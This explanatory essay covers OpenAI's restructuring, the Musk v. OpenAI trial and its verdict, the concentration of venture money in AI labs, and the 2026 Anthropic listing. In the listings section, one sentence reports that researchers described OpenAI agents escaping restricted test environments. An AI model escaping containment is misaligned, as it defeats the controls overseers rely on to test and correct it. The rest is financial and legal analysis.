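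The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's profit caps had already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of the company's cash flows if it succeeded, so 26% was a poor exchange. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by thezvi, quotes the group as noting that the warrant would pay only if OpenAI's valuation rose tenfold over 15 years, to about $5 trillion.

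A simplified example shows how the disagreement depends on OpenAI's eventual value. Suppose the caps had let investors and employees keep the first $1 trillion and had given the nonprofit everything above it. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the caps would have given the nonprofit $4 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion from its shares, before counting the warrant. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion.

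The exchange was therefore good if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary technology company, and bad if it becomes what its founders hoped. The old claim was also weaker than the example implies if, as the press had reported, the caps were going to rise by 20% a year. Still, it is hard to dismiss thezvi's point that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. A charity that exists to prepare for those futures had traded away much of its claim on the profits in them.

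### The trial

Musk told the jury in Oakland, "It is not okay to steal a charity", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v OpenAI Trial April 2026* (2026) reports that he had dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, which cut the case from 26 claims to two. He still accused OpenAI of breach of charitable trust, or misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and the defendants of unjust enrichment, or profiting unfairly from that misuse. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

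According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted the court to undo the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award damages to the nonprofit rather than to him. A law professor told the magazine that donors can rarely bring such cases. Enforcement normally falls to the attorneys general, who had let the restructuring go ahead.

OpenAI called the suit baseless and said that Musk was attacking a competitor. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that he found it hard even to understand the idea of stealing a charity, and argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money. OpenAI probably did need some for-profit arm, given how little donors had supplied. But that does not show that it needed to remove the caps, or that it paid the nonprofit enough for removing them.

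Musk's bid was awkward for him because he had tried to buy the assets he was accusing others of taking. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination on 30 April, which opened the door to evidence about the bid. His answer was already on file, since he had promised to withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped converting. Even if his motives were selfish, he could still be right about whether the charity received fair value.

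On the day of opening arguments, Axios's Pro Rata argued that the most important question, "almost regardless of the jury verdict", was whether either side could expose damaging information about the other. It thought Altman had more to lose. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue, and some shareholders had privately questioned whether he should lead it through a listing. Wall Street, by contrast, already knew many of Musk's faults and seemed to have accepted them. The column said the testimony could "make or break fortunes" because technology investors say they back people.

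On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers affirmed the decision. Musk had been seeking up to $134 billion, Axios reported. The limit was three years, and the jury found that he had known of the alleged misconduct in 2021 but did not sue until 2024, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Just Lost His $150 Billion Lawsuit*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) reported that within days OpenAI was preparing to file for a public offering. The column seems to have underrated the verdict, since three weeks of testimony had not deterred OpenAI but a ruling against the restructuring might well have.

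The jury never decided whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal and, in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), accused the judge of granting "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet". *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims.

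## The case for and against concentrating venture capital in AI labs

The jury's verdict removed the most serious legal threat to OpenAI's new shares, but it had no bearing on whether investors had overpaid for them. Primack's July 2025 Axios article, *AI is eating venture capital, or at least its dollars*, set out both sides of that question. AI start-ups received 53% of venture money worldwide in the first half of that year, and 64% in the US, according to PitchBook, which tracks private deals. They made up only 29% of the start-ups that raised money worldwide, so on average they raised much more than the rest. In the second quarter, five companies took more than a third of all US venture dollars. Primack wrote that venture capitalists had always rushed towards new technology, but that even the dotcom boom had no multibillion-dollar funding rounds, adjusted for inflation.

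### The bull case and the bear case

The bull case in Primack's article is that AI seems to be starting a bigger change than any earlier technology did, so the reward is worth the risk. Venture investors have long argued that price hardly matters if they pick a winner, since a company that would have returned 50 times their money still returns 25 times if they pay double. Primack wrote that they now had to be "check size agnostic" as well. A firm worried about owning too much of one company could use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate fund that buys shares in a single business. This protects the firm's main fund, but a limited partner (LP) who invests in both still increases their stake in the same company.

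David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has given a fuller argument for very large investments. Dong Jing's *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast the firm released that September, reports his view that too much money used to harm a software start-up, which would hire a thousand people and become less effective. An AI lab can spend the money on computing power, which improves its product directly. If George is right, the lab that raises the most pulls further ahead, and its next round is easier to justify. He was also promoting his own business, which closed seven funds worth $14.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). His argument also depends on the lead from computing power being hard for rivals to match cheaply.

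Primack's bear case starts with the large technology companies. Earlier waves of start-ups caught them by surprise, but this time they are paying attention and spending heavily themselves. He also relayed an argument that many deals with AI labs look more like project finance than venture capital.

Project finance is a common way to pay for a power station or a toll road. Investors commit a very large sum, pay it out in stages during construction and then collect their return from that one asset's revenue, often under contracts signed in advance. They give up the chance of a very large gain in exchange for fairly predictable income. Venture funds accept less predictable returns for the chance of such a gain. About 80% of venture investments return no more than the original money and fewer than 5% return 20 times or more, according to the PitchBook note *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a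 Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025).

The largest AI deals resemble project finance in that they are very large, are paid in stages and largely fund computing power. But the investors get shares, with no guarantee that customers will pay enough to cover the cost. They may have accepted a start-up's risk of failure for potential returns closer to those of a power station.

### The DeepSeek forecast

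Primack had been much more alarmed six months earlier. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. They rivalled the best American ones, and DeepSeek said it had spent less than $6 million training one of them. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. Primack wrote in Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* that this "could be an extinction-level event" for venture firms that had gone all-in on companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. He compared earlier venture disappointments, such as nanotechnology, to grenades and said this could be a nuclear bomb.

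Primack qualified the forecast. He wrote that the danger was greatest for labs that had not yet turned their models into widely distributed products, and smaller for OpenAI than for most others because it had ChatGPT. He added that nobody outside DeepSeek had confirmed how little it had spent, and that national security rules might keep Americans from using its models. The investors he had talked to over the weekend were concerned but not panicking.

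Several investors disagreed with him in public. Aaron Jacobson of the venture firm NEA told Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*, that it was probably "a gut check relative to valuations" rather than an "extinction" moment. Jacobson had less reason than most to defend OpenAI, because NEA had declined to invest in it, partly over its refusal to release its models openly. Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital was a major OpenAI backer, criticised American technologists for supporting a Chinese model that he said was "trained off of leading U.S. frontier models". Bloomberg's *VCs Who Bet $300 Billion on AI Say DeepSeek Will Fuel Industry* (2025) reported that investors at Battery Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures were "not fazed".

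Others thought cheap models would be good for venture capital as a whole. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, pointed to companies with $10 million in annual revenue and fewer than ten employees, according to TBPN Digest's *Is VC cooked?* (2025). Cheaper models could let more such companies start. Tan's reply is compatible with Primack's forecast, though, because a boom in small software companies would not rescue a fund that had put its money into the labs.

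The extinction Primack forecast did not happen. US AI start-ups raised $97 billion in 2024, then a record, and $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. In July 2026, in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, Primack revisited his forecast and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had since released much more powerful models and "massively increased their revenues". It would have been fair to call him "the Chicken Little of Sand Hill Road", after the folk-tale bird who thinks the sky is falling and the street where many venture firms have offices.

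Primack was perhaps a little hard on himself. OpenAI and Anthropic had the customers and products that he had said would offer some protection, so their success is a weak test of what he wrote about labs without them. SpaceX's purchase of xAI for $250 billion in early 2026 is also a weak test, because Musk ran both companies and the price may not reflect what an independent buyer would have paid. Still, Primack had used the word "extinction" about firms that went all-in on model companies, and those that went all-in on the two leaders did extremely well.

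### Why Primack raised the worry again

In his July 2026 article, Primack mostly gave a new warning. Two weeks earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that was cheaper than its American rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told Axios that people should use excellent open-source models. He also signed a public letter supporting open-weight models, as did Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Primack noted that the signatories probably expected open models to increase demand for what they sell. Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in OpenAI, so their support for open models hedged that investment.

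Open-weight models threaten the labs' profits more than their technology. When anyone may run a model, many companies can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing power. A lab that has spent billions on training has to charge more to recover its money, so it needs a model good enough that customers will pay the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to enthusiasm for open models by arguing that they could be dangerous, and critics on social media accused the two companies of wanting regulation to protect them from competitors. The argument does suit both companies, but the danger may still be real.

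In Axios' *Apple could win the AI race without running* (April 2026), Primack had already suggested that Apple could benefit from other companies' AI spending by selling the devices on which people use AI and taking a cut of the labs' sales through its App Store. He wrote that some venture capitalists "with big AI positions" had been quietly making this argument, though he called it "not a sure bet", partly because OpenAI was designing its own device. On this view, the labs' investors could do badly even if AI becomes as important as the bulls expect.

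Primack's third reason for his July warning was SpaceX, which had listed in June and was now treated by investors partly as an AI company. Its shares had fallen 49% from their peak, to 15% below the offer price. Primack thought investors would use the share price as a guide to valuing OpenAI and Anthropic.

Primack also recalled that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had warned him on stage in late 2025 that "the LLM bubble might be bursting next year", as Axios reported at the time. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Delangue's business benefits when customers choose open models, and the valuations of the two biggest labs rose steeply in 2026, the year he thought the bubble might burst.

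### How much the two labs took

Primack based the warning on a figure he credited to PitchBook, that OpenAI and Anthropic had received over 60% of all venture dollars committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026. Silverio (2026), in *Venture Capital Has Never Been This Concentrated*, put their share at 53%.

PitchBook's numbers support the lower figure. US start-ups raised $412.7 billion in those six months, of which $355.9 billion went to AI companies (Stanford, Zheng and Gao 2026, *Venture Monitor*). GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reported a $122 billion round for OpenAI and a first round of $30 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. These rounds total $217 billion, which is 53% of all venture funding and 61% of AI funding. Primack's figure was therefore probably the share of AI funding, mislabeled as the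 share of all funding.

His argument still holds after the correction, since two companies taking more than half of the money is a much greater concentration than the one he had described a year before. The concentration was even greater among mature start-ups. By the end of May, four rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 86.4% of late-stage venture dollars, according to *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised* (Garfinkle, 2026).

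These percentages count money promised as well as money paid. Stanford and colleagues note that $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion came from earlier commitments. Primack wrote in Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026) that OpenAI might never receive all the money Amazon had pledged.

### Whose money is at risk

Primack wrote in July that venture funds had invested "hundreds of billions of dollars" in a few labs, but that figure is probably too high. US venture firms raised $74.9 billion from investors in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have supplied only about two-thirds of the $217 billion. The firms also had money left from earlier funds, but much of the capital in the largest AI deals has come from big technology companies, as Stanford pointed out in 2025. If a lab failed, Amazon or Microsoft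 might lose more than any pension fund.

This also weakens the complaint that the labs are taking money from other start-ups. Silverio argues that ideas outside AI are going unfunded, and notes that North American biotech, fintech, health technology and cybersecurity companies raised about half as much in 2025 as in 2021. But 2021 was the peak of the previous boom, and Stanford thought the largest AI deals were probably not diverting funds, because Amazon and its peers would not otherwise have backed small biotech companies. PitchBook estimated that 5,674 start-ups raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which put the year on course for a record.

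LPs have a better reason to worry, because a pension fund that backs ten venture firms to spread its risk may find that most of them own OpenAI and Anthropic. Primack warned in April that LPs could end up "overallocated to a small number of names", and that funds' results would start to look alike. An LP's other investments may not help much, because the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 39.7% of the index's value in November 2025, partly because of AI.

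Stanford judged in the same note that the venture market was probably in an AI bubble, with prices rising sharply and investors driven by envy and the fear of missing out. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic could still be major winners. Both views can be true because in most technology booms a few companies justify their prices and the rest do not, which is an argument for owning the leaders and against paying high prices for everyone else. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* that Airtable, a software company valued at $11.7 billion in 2021, sold for $1.28 billion in cash in 2026.

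### What a late investor needs

The price a fund pays matters a great deal, even if it picks the right company. Suppose a fund put $10 million into Anthropic in early 2026, when the $30 billion round valued the company at $380 billion. To triple its money, the fund would need Anthropic to be worth $1.14 trillion, assuming Anthropic issued no more shares. To make 20 times its money, as the best venture investments do, it would need a valuation of $7.6 trillion.

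Anthropic sold $65 billion of new shares at a valuation of $965 billion in the second quarter, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Ignoring any shares for employees, the two sales would have reduced the fund's percentage of the company by about 12%, so the valuation at which the fund triples its money rises to roughly $1.29 trillion. At the offer price, the fund's $10 million stake would have been worth about $35 million.

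That is a very high return in under a year, and it supports the view that the size of the cheque mattered less than the choice of company. A fund that waited for the second-quarter round would have had only about $14.7 million from the same investment. Primack had written in July that LPs might lose patience even if the "grand slams are downgraded to doubles", and the later investment would not yet have doubled. Both gains are also on paper, since early shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

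### The listings of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to go public in the spring of 2026. In an interview that March, Primack had said OpenAI was more likely to list first, partly because its finance chief had helped take another company public, and predicted that the size of either lab's losses would shock the market. He was wrong about the order. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Researchers had recently described OpenAI agents escaping restricted test environments, so the concern had some basis. But the delay also spared OpenAI from publishing its accounts, and it could afford to wait. In October, *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) reported that OpenAI was said to be raising another $30 billion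 privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, up from $852 billion in its previous round.

Anthropic's filing included its accounts for the first half of the year. Whether or not the losses shocked investors, they bought the shares, and Anthropic priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The $1.5 trillion valuation was well below the $2 trillion that Primack had mentioned as speculation in October. The shares opened 34% above the offer price on 19 November and closed 17% above it, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Wall Street still can't price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted on 7 December that the shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the listing.

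The way investors value such a company helps explain swings of that size. They estimate the cash it will produce each year, discount the later years and add a "terminal value" for everything after the forecast ends. Nizar Tarhuni of PitchBook told a Fortune conference that investors in AI companies may have to accept that 80% of the value is terminal value, more than a decade away. He thought Anthropic was an exception because it was growing fast enough for investors to rely on the cash it might produce within two or three years. Leaked figures that Primack linked to in October put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the offer price was about 22 times annual revenue, which is cheap if revenue keeps multiplying but very expensive if open-weight models force prices down.

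One poor week after a listing is weak evidence either way. PitchBook's Emily Zheng told Garfinkle before the offering that a strong performance would validate the labs' private valuations and a weak one would raise the question of whether they were "wildly overvalued". Only three of the ten largest US technology listings before this year's were trading higher a year later, which is a reason for caution.

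Public investors had become nervous about the whole sector by then. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, published on 30 November, the venture investor David Cahn (2026) wrote that AI shares were "nosediving" because spending on data centres and chips had reached unsustainable levels, even though the technology was making "incredible progress". Private investors had been far more cheerful in October, according to The Information's *The Party Is Still Going Strong for Private Tech*. The labs cannot ignore this difference in mood for long. Primack wrote in October that their revenue was not keeping pace with their spending, and if OpenAI lists, investors will be able to compare it with Anthropic's share price.
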